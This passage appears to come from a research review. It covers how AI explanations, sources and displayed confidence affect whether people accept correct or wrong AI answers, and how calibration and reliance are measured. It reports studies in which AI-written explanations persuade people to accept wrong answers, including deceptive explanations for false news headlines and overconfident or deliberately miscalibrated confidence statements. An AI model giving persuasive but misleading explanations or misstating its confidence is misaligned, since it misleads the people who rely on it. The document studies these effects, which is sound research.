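Without sources, explanations raised agreement by 11.0 points for correct answers and 4.6 points for wrong ones, so discrimination improved by 6.4 points. With sources, explanations raised agreement by 6.5 points for correct answers and 8.7 points for wrong ones, so discrimination fell by 2.2 points. Averaged over both cases, agreement rose by about 8.8 points for correct answers and 6.7 for wrong ones. Discrimination therefore improved by about 2 points, with an approximate 95% interval from −5 to 9 points if all answers are treated as independent.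 Explanations clearly made people more likely to agree, but it is unclear from this experiment whether they made people better or worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

The rise for wrong answers is somewhat uncertain. Without sources, it was 4.6 points, with an interval of about −2 to 11, which includes zero. Only the average over the cases with and without sources, which has an interval of about 2 to 11 points, gives reasonable evidence that explanations increased over-reliance.

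Kim and colleagues report a strong interaction between explanations and correctness (p < 0.001) for the accuracy of people's final answers. Agreeing with a wrong answer makes a person wrong, so an explanation that raises agreement with every answer improves accuracy when the AI is right and lowers it when the AI is wrong. Here accuracy rose by 11.0 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.6 points when it was wrong. The difference of 15.6 points is the sum of the two increases in agreement, so it measures the shift towards acceptance, not a loss of discrimination. A change in discrimination would appear as an interaction between explanations and correctness for agreement itself, and the researchers report no significant interaction for that measure.

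Participants' ratings suggest that explanations did so little to help them tell right answers from wrong ones because the explanations for wrong answers seemed just as good. Participants rated how well each response justified its answer on a scale from 1 to 7, and responses with explanations averaged 5.52 when the answer was correct and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations also raised people's confidence in their own final answers, from 4.55 to 5.26 when Theta was right and from 4.92 to 5.47 when it was wrong.

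Each participant saw explained and unexplained answers side by side, which may have made the unexplained ones look worse than they would have alone. In the closing questionnaire, 28 people wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation. Part of the measured effect may therefore reflect distrust of unexplained answers.

### Sources and contradictions

Sources had a different effect from explanations. Without an explanation, adding links raised agreement with correct answers by 6.2 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.0, improving discrimination by 16.2 points (interaction p = 0.002). When the response already had an explanation, adding links improved discrimination by only 7.6 points, but the experiment was too small to establish that explanations weaken the benefit of sources.

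Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. Among those shown links with a wrong answer, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who didn't. Since people chose whether to click, some of this difference may reflect how careful or doubtful they already were. The links were also better than those many chatbots provide, because all of them were real and most of the information in them was accurate.

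*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a similar pattern among people checking facts with an AI assistant. Some participants saw the evidence the assistant had found but not its verdict. Their accuracy was 79.3% when the verdict was correct, compared with 71.3% at baseline, and 64.0% when it was wrong, not clearly different from the baseline of 61.5%. The other forms of assistance helped when the assistant was right but led people to rely on it too much when it was wrong. Both experiments suggest that material people can use to check an answer helps them tell correct answers from wrong ones more than an argument for the answer does.

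Kim and colleagues also looked at explanations that contradict themselves. The wrong response about Brazil, for instance, put the country's share of South America's population at more than two thirds, but gave figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3% when it did not (p = 0.002).

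This evidence is weaker than the evidence on sources because the researchers did not vary contradictions deliberately. They found contradictions afterwards in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers. Comparing those three with the other nine also means comparing different questions, and the three questions may have been easier to get right for other reasons. None of the explanations for correct answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions would make people reject correct answers too. If they did, they might make people accept fewer answers without helping them tell correct answers from wrong ones.

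### How general is the effect?

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) reported early evidence that explanations make people agree with an AI whether or not it is right. They compared explanations with a display of the AI's confidence on three tasks. On two of the tasks, judging beer reviews and answering law-school admission questions, explaining the AI's top choice made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. On the third, judging book reviews, it made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes on that task were easy for people to spot, which may be why the explanations didn't mislead them.

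In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) directly tested the interaction between explanation and correctness. They asked 240 people with experience of used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. Each person saw 16 listings, with advice that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had generated from the photographs and specifications. The advice was correct 75% of the time. Half of the participants saw a written explanation with every piece of advice, and the other half saw none.

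Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% (p = 0.007). Acceptance of wrong advice rose from 60.0% to 62.3%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The two increases did not differ significantly (p = 0.39), so the results do not show that explanations worked only on correct advice.

The experiment doesn't rule out a useful improvement in discrimination either. Explanations multiplied the odds of accepting correct advice by about 1.15 times as much as they multiplied the odds of accepting wrong advice. A ratio of 1 would mean no change in discrimination on this scale. The approximate 95% interval for the ratio, calculated from the published estimate and its standard error, is 0.84 to 1.59.

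Explanations made people's final decisions 2.9 points more accurate, as Mishra and colleagues had predicted (p = 0.025, one-sided). The researchers warn that this is not evidence that people got better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, because accepting more advice improves accuracy when the AI is usually right. If the AI had been right half the time, the same increases in acceptance of correct and incorrect advice would have added only 1.2 points.

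The researchers also varied whether people saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications along with the overall advice. Showing these verdicts raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.8% to 74.7% and of wrong advice from 58.1% to 64.2%. The increases were similar, and the difference between them was again not significant (p = 0.91). Seeing that the two verdicts agreed made people more likely to accept the overall advice, even though the researchers had chosen the listings so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was correct.

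An explanation does not always make people more likely to accept an AI's answer. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, an early experiment with ChatGPT, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) tested what they call bogus explanations, which sound plausible but have nothing to do with how the AI reached its prediction. Eighty people guessed whether songs had come first or last in past Eurovision Song Contests, then saw a supposed AI's predictions and could change their guesses. The researchers made half the predictions correct and had a little under half contradict the person's guess. For one group, ChatGPT wrote a reason for each prediction based on a randomly chosen line of the song's lyrics.

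Seven of the 40 people who saw these explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with 10 of the 40 who saw only the predictions. Chance could easily produce a difference this small. The group that saw explanations also had better reason to keep their own guesses, because they had guessed right 70% of the time before seeing any predictions, compared with 63% for the other group. The explanations may not have reduced reliance, but nothing here suggests that they increased it.

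This may be because people had already committed to an answer. In both groups, they switched only about 8% of the time when the AI disagreed with them, so an explanation had little chance to change their answers. Kim's participants had not committed to an answer beforehand, and they faced questions that researchers had chosen for being hard. In the Eurovision study, the group with explanations nonetheless reported more trust in the AI on a questionnaire, although only 31 people across both groups completed it.

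### When the reasoning is wrong but the answer is right

An explanation can be wrong even when its answer is right. *Seeing the reasoning*, the study in which 68 people checked factual claims, varied the correctness of the reasoning. In its published example, the AI is asked whether Miami is on the American West Coast and correctly says no. In the flawed version of the reasoning, the AI places Miami in California, then says it is on the Atlantic and still reaches the right conclusion.

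The study combined correct or flawed reasoning with a closing sentence that expressed certainty, one that expressed doubt, or neither. Each participant saw all six combinations. The researchers also assigned each participant to one of three formats, with the reasoning shown immediately, after a short delay, or only when they pressed a button. Participants decided whether to accept each answer, and rated their trust in the information from 1 to 5 and their confidence in their decision from 1 to 7.

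| | Trust in the information | Answers accepted | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 4.09 | 94% | 5.77 |
| Flawed reasoning | 3.81 | 86% | 5.47 |
| Wording: certain | 4.14 | 96% | 5.96 |
| Wording: neither | 3.97 | 91% | 5.59 |
| Wording: doubtful | 3.75 | 84% | 5.31 |

Flawed reasoning lowered all three measures, and so did expressing doubt rather than certainty. The format made no significant difference. In cases like the Miami example, people were accepting a correct answer, so the 86% acceptance rate for flawed reasoning doesn't measure over-reliance. In such cases, the 8-point drop caused by flawed reasoning is a rise in under-reliance. This suggests that visible flaws can make people reject correct answers as well as wrong ones, which may help explain the contradictions that Kim and colleagues found.

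The design could have shown whether wording that expresses certainty makes people overlook bad reasoning. Testing this requires a difference in differences, which is the effect of such wording on trust in flawed reasoning minus its effect on trust in correct reasoning. The paper reports only the average effect of each factor, so it does not answer this question. The study also lacked a group without reasoning to read, so it did not test the claim in its discussion that flawed reasoning reduced trust more than showing none.

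In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. One group of 40 worked alone, and the other three groups of 40 received advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o that was always correct. One of these three groups saw no explanation, one saw a correct explanation, and one saw a wrong explanation that described features of a different style. Participants could open a guide to the three styles to check what they read.

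| Support | Correct with support | Correct afterwards, without support | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

The advice was always correct, so the first column gives the correct acceptance rate for the three groups that received advice. People accepted fewer correct answers with wrong explanations than with correct explanations (p = 0.021), but not clearly fewer than with no explanation (p = 0.29). So people responded to the quality of an explanation, but a wrong one hardly deterred them from accepting a correct answer. Without wrong advice, the experiment can't measure a wrong acceptance rate or show whether the same explanations would have helped people catch an error.

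Spitzer and colleagues mainly wanted to know what people had learned. Afterwards, participants classified six new buildings without help and described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions. People who had read wrong explanations described the styles less well than people who had received advice alone (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple tests). They also classified fewer of the new buildings correctly than people who had read correct explanations, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.085), and they did about as well as the group with advice alone. The evidence that wrong explanations harmed understanding is therefore stronger than the evidence that they harmed later performance. An acceptance rate would not show either kind of harm, since the people who read wrong explanations had accepted correct answers 86% of the time.

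## Asking for a probability: the calibration gap and the discrimination gap

A person's decision to accept an AI's answer doesn't show how sure they were. Researchers can ask for a trust rating on a Likert scale, which is a fixed set of ordered steps such as 1 to 7, but no step corresponds to a particular accuracy. If 60% of an AI's answers are right, researchers can't tell whether an average rating of 5 out of 7 is too high.

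If someone gives each of 50 answers an 80% chance of being right, about 40 should be right. If only 30 (60%) are, the estimates were 20 points too high.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people for probability estimates to find out whether readers can judge from a model's explanation how likely its answer is to be right. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

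### Human confidence and model confidence

The researchers compared people's estimates with the model's own numerical confidence, which participants never saw. They took this confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. For multiple-choice questions, they used its probabilities for the letters A to D, rescaled to add up to 100%. For short-answer questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it assigned to "true".

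OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered 350 exam-style questions from the MMLU collection, and a small version of GPT-4o answered 336 trivia questions. The researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so many were hard for the models. GPT-3.5 got 55% right, PaLM 2 got 50%, and the small GPT-4o got 63%.

In the two main experiments, 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' default explanations. In the second, 179 people saw explanations of varying length and certainty.

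### Two scores for the same estimates

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence is from accuracy. Researchers sort the estimates into bins, for example 80–90% and 90–100%, and compare average confidence with the share of correct answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |average confidence in bin − share correct in bin|

Suppose Ann judges ten AI answers. She gives five of them a 90% chance of being right, and three are right. She gives the other five a 60% chance, and two are right. Her ECE is 0.5 × |0.90 − 0.60| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.40| = 0.25.

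The AUC ("area under the curve") measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Ann's answers form 25 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher estimate in 9 pairs and ties in 12, so her AUC is (9 + 6) / 25 = 0.60. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

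Ben and Cleo judge the same ten answers:

| | Estimates | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% for five answers, 60% for five | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Ben | 50% for every answer | 0 | 0.50 |
| Cleo | 95% for the correct answers, 85% for the wrong ones | 0.45 | 1.00 |

Ben's estimates are perfectly calibrated but don't help identify the wrong answers. Cleo gives every right answer a higher probability than any wrong one, but she is still far too confident in the wrong ones.

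In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, the calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence and the model's in how well each matches accuracy, which the researchers assess with ECE. The discrimination gap is the corresponding difference in AUC. (Other researchers use the first term differently. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of how well models state their own confidence, it means a model's average confidence minus its accuracy.)

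### Default explanations

| | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5, multiple choice** | | |
| Model confidence | 0.104 | 0.751 |
| People, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.589 |
| People, wording matched to model confidence | 0.150 | 0.694 |
| **PaLM 2, multiple choice** | | |
| Model confidence | 0.154 | 0.746 |
| People, default explanations | 0.291 | 0.602 |
| People, wording matched to model confidence | 0.225 | 0.652 |
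| **GPT-4o, trivia** | | |
| Model confidence | 0.141 | 0.781 |
| People, default explanations | 0.165 | 0.593 |
| People, wording matched to model confidence | 0.111 | 0.689 |

With default explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' own probabilities were a much better guide, and the difference, called the discrimination gap, was between 0.14 and 0.19 for all three models. The models therefore had information about which answers were doubtful, but readers didn't get it from the explanations.

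The calibration gap varied more, from 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM 2 to 0.02 for GPT-4o. The small gap for GPT-4o doesn't show how the model and people differed in overconfidence, because ECE treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike. On the trivia questions, the model tended to be underconfident. A related score that counts only overconfidence was 0.008 for the model and 0.084 for people.

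The choice of questions also affects calibration. GPT-4o answered 85% of a larger sample of trivia questions correctly, compared with 63% of those in the experiment. Someone who gave every answer an 85% chance of being correct would be perfectly calibrated on the larger sample and 22 points overconfident in the experiment. So some of the overconfidence may come from selecting hard questions. This is less of a problem for the discrimination finding, since that person's AUC would be 0.5 on both sets.

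### Longer explanations

The first experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much confidence the explanations added. The second comes closer to showing this. The researchers told the models to write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, regardless of their actual confidence. Each version came in three lengths: long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words), and a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

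People were more confident in an answer when the explanation expressed more certainty or was longer. Steyvers and colleagues report the evidence as Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real difference with how well they fit no difference. A factor above 10 counts as strong evidence. The factor was 25 for long explanations compared with short ones, and over 100 for short explanations compared with bare statements.

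Longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 is moderate evidence of no difference.

The paper's most important result for the study of persuasion is that longer explanations made people more confident without making their confidence a better guide to which answers were right. Each question appeared about equally often at every length, so the longer explanations were not paired with better answers. This is a shift in acceptance bias, and a clearer example of "persuasive but not informative" than the explanations Palod and colleagues used that phrase to describe.

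But the bare statements gave no reasons, so part of the effect may come from having reasons to read rather than from length. Comparing the same reasons with and without empty padding would separate the two.

The assigned wording probably also kept discrimination low at every explanation length, because "I am sure" was as likely to introduce a doubtful answer as a solid one. Some explanations also contained made-up doubts about correct answers. One question asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity but, told to sound unsure, wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction. The short version of this explanation ended with a different answer.

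### Wording that matches the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if models sounded sure only when their internal confidence was high. They reused data from the second experiment, keeping only the estimates for which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, the matching wording was "not sure" for confidence up to 65%, "somewhat sure" from 65% to 75%, and "sure" above 75%.

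In this subset, the discrimination gap shrank by about two thirds for GPT-3.5, a third for PaLM 2 and a half for GPT-4o. Calibration improved for all three.

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.65 and the ECE 0.20, both still better than with default explanations. Another experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more sure or less sure, gave similar results. But nobody in these experiments saw only matched wording, and people who did might learn to rely on it more.

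Better discrimination didn't lead to better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Someone who correctly doubts answer A still has to choose between B, C and D.

### Newer models

Newer models may be able to give readers more reliable confidence estimates. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) tested models on clinical questions and found that GPT-5 was slightly underconfident, with an accuracy of 82% to 84%, while GPT-4o was overconfident. In *ConfidenceBench*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, but gave clearly higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. Both tests measured the confidence that models state when asked,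 so they don't show what readers would infer from an ordinary explanation.

Several recent experiments measured people's confidence in their own answers after AI help. This is a different quantity, since someone who firmly rejects the AI's answer has high confidence in their own and low confidence in the AI's. The results still resemble those of Steyvers and colleagues:

- Fernandes and colleagues gave people ten logic problems and a 100-step slider for confidence. People overestimated their performance whether they saw only the AI's answer, a summary of its reasoning or a full trace. Summaries from GPT-5 raised trust without improving performance. Overestimation was greatest with full traces, but those came from a different model, gpt-oss-20b.
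- *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compared rhetorical patterns for AI advice. Confidence rose after the advice with every pattern, including those that did not improve accuracy.
- In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Its explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

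*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that the type of explanation substantially changed how well confidence tracked accuracy. *Confirmation bias* (2025) used stated probabilities and found that showing people a model's arguments did not significantly increase how far they moved towards the correct answer (p = 0.38).

### Showing people a number

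Developers could also display the model's confidence. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Some saw a statement that the AI's prediction was correct "N times out of 10" on similar cases. They followed the AI more when its confidence was high, but their final predictions were no more accurate. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, so they could do little to improve on its predictions when it was unsure. Charts showing how each fact influenced the prediction had no clear effect on trust or accuracy, but only nine people saw them.

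A displayed number can also mislead. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had 126 people identify American cities from photographs with an AI's help. The AI was 70% accurate in every group, but its average displayed confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%. The rate of "misuse", meaning reliance on wrong advice, was 41% with the overconfident AI and 28% with the calibrated one. Only 26% of people noticed the overconfidence, and trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, so a questionnaire alone would not have revealed the problem.

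In a second experiment, the researchers told people about the miscalibration and gave them feedback during practice. Most people now recognized an overconfident AI and misused it less, but they also rejected more of its correct advice, and their final accuracy did not clearly improve.

People can learn to correct for a badly scaled confidence score with enough feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an AI's confidence and asked them to judge whether the AI was right, with feedback after each of 50 rounds. With an overconfident AI, the wrong acceptance rate fell from 62% in the first ten rounds to 19% in the last ten. Chatbot users rarely get feedback this quick or clear.

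### Bets and scoring rules

Steyvers and colleagues paid participants a flat $5 or $8, so careless estimates didn't reduce their pay. Bets are one way to give people a reason to think carefully. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, showed people 60 made-up questions with a simulated AI's answers and confidence. Participants judged whether each answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on that judgment. They won the amount of the bet if they were correct and lost it otherwise.

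One group saw five wrong answers given with high confidence near the start. This group bet 5 cents on average and judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89% for a group that saw no such errors. In a further test, a single confident error had no clear effect on bets (p = 0.24).

Dhuliawala and colleagues use the size of the bet as a proxy for trust in the AI, but people were betting on their own judgment. Someone certain that the AI was wrong would bet 10 cents, just like someone certain that it was right.

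An average bet of 7 cents doesn't mean 70% confidence. If q is the chance that a person's judgment is right, a bet of b cents wins b(2q − 1) cents on average. At 60% confidence, that is 1 cent for a 5-cent bet and 2 cents for a 10-cent bet. Anyone who is more than 50% sure and wants to win as much as possible on average should bet the maximum. Smaller bets partly reflect dislike of risk.

A proper scoring rule solves this problem by making an honest probability the best response. The best-known example is the Brier score, which *ConfidenceBench* uses to grade models. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a person believes q and states p, the expected penalty is:

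q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on what the person states, and the first is zero only when p equals q. Someone who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying so, 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.30 for saying 100%. Saying 75% adds only 0.0025 to the penalty, so people have little incentive to avoid small exaggerations when the whole bonus is a few cents.

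The Brier score is a good basis for payment but a poor summary of results, because it mixes calibration with discrimination. In the invented example, Cleo, who could tell every right answer from every wrong one, has the worst score (0.36), behind Ben (0.25) and Ann (0.31).

### What good calibration can hide

People use probabilities unevenly. They favor round numbers, and "50%" may mean even odds or simply "no idea". They may also read a displayed percentage as something else. Li and Steyvers modeled this with a formula in which a is the AI's stated confidence and v is the accuracy that a person takes it to imply:

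ln[v/(1 − v)] = b + w × ln[a/(1 − a)]

Before any feedback, b averaged 0.60 and w averaged 0.69. With these values, a person treats 10% as about 29%, 50% as about 65% and 90% as about 89%.

If people distort their own estimates in a similar way, some of the measured ECE will come from clumsy use of numbers rather than misplaced trust. The AUC avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of a person's estimates, although heavy rounding creates ties. Pooling estimates from people who use the scale differently can still lower the AUC. Steyvers and colleagues avoided this by calculating it separately for each participant.

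They had too few estimates from each person to calculate ECE separately, so they pooled everyone's estimates, which lets errors cancel out. Suppose two people each give ten answers an 80% chance of being right. All ten of the first person's answers are right, but only six of the second person's are. Together, 80% of the answers are right, so their pooled ECE is zero, even though the first person was underconfident and the second overconfident.

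Correcting average confidence may not improve discrimination. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reports 554 decisions by GPT-4.1, which had an average confidence of 97% but was right only 53% of the time. Rescaling brought average confidence down to 53%, but the AUC stayed low, going from 0.64 to 0.62. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites several studies in which calibration and discrimination were only weakly correlated across confidence scores.

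People, too, can be well calibrated on average and still be very sure of particular wrong answers. A study of persuasion therefore also needs to measure the average probability people assign to wrong answers, with and without the explanation.

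## Asking before and after: changes of mind as the measure

Someone who gives a wrong answer a 90% chance of being right after reading an explanation may have given it the same chance before reading it. One way to get a baseline is to ask people for an answer before the AI gives its own.

Most researchers in this area now ask people to answer alone, then show them the AI's advice and let them revise. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this method. It comes from research on human advice, in which psychologists call the person deciding the "judge" and the other person the "advisor".

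### Three moments of measurement

In an invented example, researchers ask people at three points how likely a particular answer is to be right. The answer is wrong.

| When people are asked | Average probability given to the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Before any AI answer | 35% |
| After the AI's bare answer | 55% |
| After the AI's explanation | 65% |

Learning the AI's answer accounts for the rise from 35% to 55%, and the explanation accounts for the further rise to 65%. Researchers who skip the middle question see only the total rise of 30 points.

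Many experiments don't ask people for a decision between showing them the AI's answer and showing them the explanation. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made a prediction, saw the AI's prediction together with a written explanation, and decided again.

Asking people three times also has a drawback, because they have already reacted to the bare answer by the time they read the explanation, whereas a chatbot normally gives both at once. The usual alternative is to show some people the bare answer and others the answer with its explanation, then compare how much each group changed its mind.

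Guo and colleagues also use people's own first answers to work out how well their ideal decision-maker could do.

### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far people move towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first estimates 40, receives advice of 60 and settles on 55, the weight is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person kept their own estimate, and a weight of 1 means they adopted the advice.

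The formula doesn't include the true value. If it is 58, this person's error fell from 18 to 3. If it is 38, their error rose from 2 to 17. The weight is 0.75 in both cases, so an explanation that raises the average weight may be helping people or misleading them. Researchers can tell which by calculating the weight separately for good and bad advice.

Schultze (2019) bases the weight that advice deserves on expertise, starting from the premise that equally expert people's opinions should count equally. One person with one equally expert advisor should then give the advice a weight of 0.5, and a group of three should give it 0.25, because the group's estimate already combines three opinions. This standard can show that people trust an advisor too much in general, but not whether they noticed that a particular piece of advice was wrong.

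The formula is also unreliable when the advice is close to or the same as the first estimate. Someone who moves from 40 to 43 after advice of 41 has a weight of 3, and someone whose first estimate matched the advice has no weight, because the formula would divide by zero. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites several studies in which people discounted advice more when it was further from their first judgment. Two explanations can therefore produce different weights simply because one came with advice further from people's first estimates.

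### Switching to correct advice and resisting wrong advice

Many experiments ask for a choice, such as true or false, and not a number. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures for this case:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people switch to the right answer, out of all cases in which they were wrong at first and the AI's advice was correct.
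- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which people keep the right answer, out of all cases in which they were right at first and the AI's advice was wrong.

Suppose people make 200 judgments on yes-or-no questions, and half of the AI's advice is wrong.

| First answer | AI's advice | Cases | Right in the end | Wrong in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | 40 | 16 | 24 |
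| Right | Wrong | 60 | 42 | 18 |
| Right | Correct | 60 | 58 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40 | 4 | 36 |

Relative AI reliance is 16/40, or 40%, and relative self-reliance is 42/60, or 70%. The wrong acceptance rate is 54%, because people ended up with the AI's wrong answer in 54 of 100 cases. In 36 of those cases they had already chosen the wrong answer before they saw the advice, and in the other 18 they switched from the right answer to the wrong one after seeing it.

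Neither measure is much use alone, because someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on relative AI reliance and someone who always ignores it scores 100% on relative self-reliance. Each scores 0% on the other measure. Comparing how often people switch to correct advice with how often they switch to wrong advice shows how well they tell the two apart. Here they switch to correct advice 40% of the time and to wrong advice 30% of the time, a difference of 10 percentage points.

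Even this difference doesn't show that people assessed the AI's explanation. People tend to be less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones, so they may switch more readily when they are wrong, whatever the advice looks like. That self-knowledge is useful, but separating it from the explanation's effect requires a comparison with people who saw the advice without an explanation.

### The cases left out

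The two measures use only the 100 cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first. Schemmer and colleagues exclude the rest for two reasons. If someone agrees with the AI at first and keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or on themselves. If they then switch to a different answer, it is doubtful whether the switch counts as reliance.

This is a serious omission for a study of persuasive explanations. When the person and the AI are both wrong, a fluent explanation may turn a hunch into a firm belief or stop the person from having second thoughts. Neither measure would change, but asking people how confident they are before and after would reveal the effect.

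Questions with more than two options create another gap. If the correct answer is A, the person says B, the AI argues for C and the person switches to C, then the AI has persuaded them of something false. But this doesn't count as a failure of relative self-reliance, because the person's first answer was also wrong.

Other schemes cover more cases. Raees and Papangelis describe one by Cabitza and colleagues that names all eight combinations of right and wrong across the first answer, the advice and the final answer. If all three are wrong, for example, the outcome is "detrimental reliance". Two of the 22 reviewed experiments took this approach, while ten used Schemmer's.

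### Highlighted words in hotel reviews

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant classified 16 reviews, first alone and then with an AI's verdict. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose reviews so that half of its verdicts were wrong. For one group, the AI also highlighted the words that had most influenced its verdict.

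| | Switched to correct advice | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 28.1% |
| Verdict with highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% | 30.5% |

Without highlights, people switched to correct and wrong advice almost equally often. With highlights, they switched to correct advice more often (p = 0.05), and the small fall in relative self-reliance could easily be chance (p = 0.54). Schemmer and colleagues conclude that people weren't just following the AI more, since that would also have significantly lowered relative self-reliance.

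The data don't show whether the highlights helped people tell correct AI answers from wrong ones or made them readier to switch in general. Two changes can be the same size even if only one is statistically significant. The difference between the two switching rates rose by about 7 points, but its approximate 95% interval, calculated from the published test statistics, runs from −5 to 19 points.

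In another experiment, the measures moved in opposite directions because people accepted more of the AI's advice, both correct and wrong. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples led people to switch to correct advice more often than explanations based only on features of the case did. The explanations with examples also made people worse at resisting wrong advice, lowering relative self-reliance by 1.0% to 24.6% (95% interval) compared with no explanation.

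### Deceptive explanations of news headlines

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested written explanations, which, unlike highlighted words, can make an argument. In the study, 589 Americans each judged 20 true and false news headlines. They rated each headline on a slider from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw feedback from an AI and could then revise their rating.

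The AI labeled each headline true or false, and about half of the labels were wrong. One group of 289 people saw only the label, while the other 300 also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. One false headline was about a Planned Parenthood event named "Abort-a-Palooza". The AI labeled it true and explained that the organization was launching a nationwide bus tour. The researchers call explanations for correct labels honest and those for wrong labels deceptive.

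These are the average ratings after the feedback, calculated from the published regression:

| | Correct label only | Correct label, honest explanation | Wrong label only | Wrong label, deceptive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True headlines | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |
| True minus false | 1.94 | 2.16 | 0.22 | −0.28 |

The wrong label caused most of the change in belief. Compared with a correct label, it raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 and lowered belief in true headlines by 1.01. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.25 and lowered belief in true ones by the same amount. With both the wrong label and the deceptive explanation, people believed false headlines slightly more than true ones.

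The paper's text gives larger numbers for true headlines (−1.72 for the wrong label and −0.72 for the explanation), but these are interaction terms, not the drop in belief.

The p-value of 0.009 for false headlines also needs caution, because it is for a coefficient of 0.32 that adds the sizes of two effects: the 0.25 rise caused by explaining a wrong label and the 0.07 fall caused by explaining a correct one. It is therefore evidence that explanations pulled people towards the AI's label, whether the label was right or wrong.

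### Were deceptive explanations more persuasive than honest ones?

The paper's best-known claim is that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues had not preregistered this comparison, which used the absolute difference between each person's ratings before and after the explanation. Ratings of true headlines moved by an average of 0.54 after an honest explanation and 0.94 after a deceptive one. For false headlines, the averages were 0.39 and 0.68.

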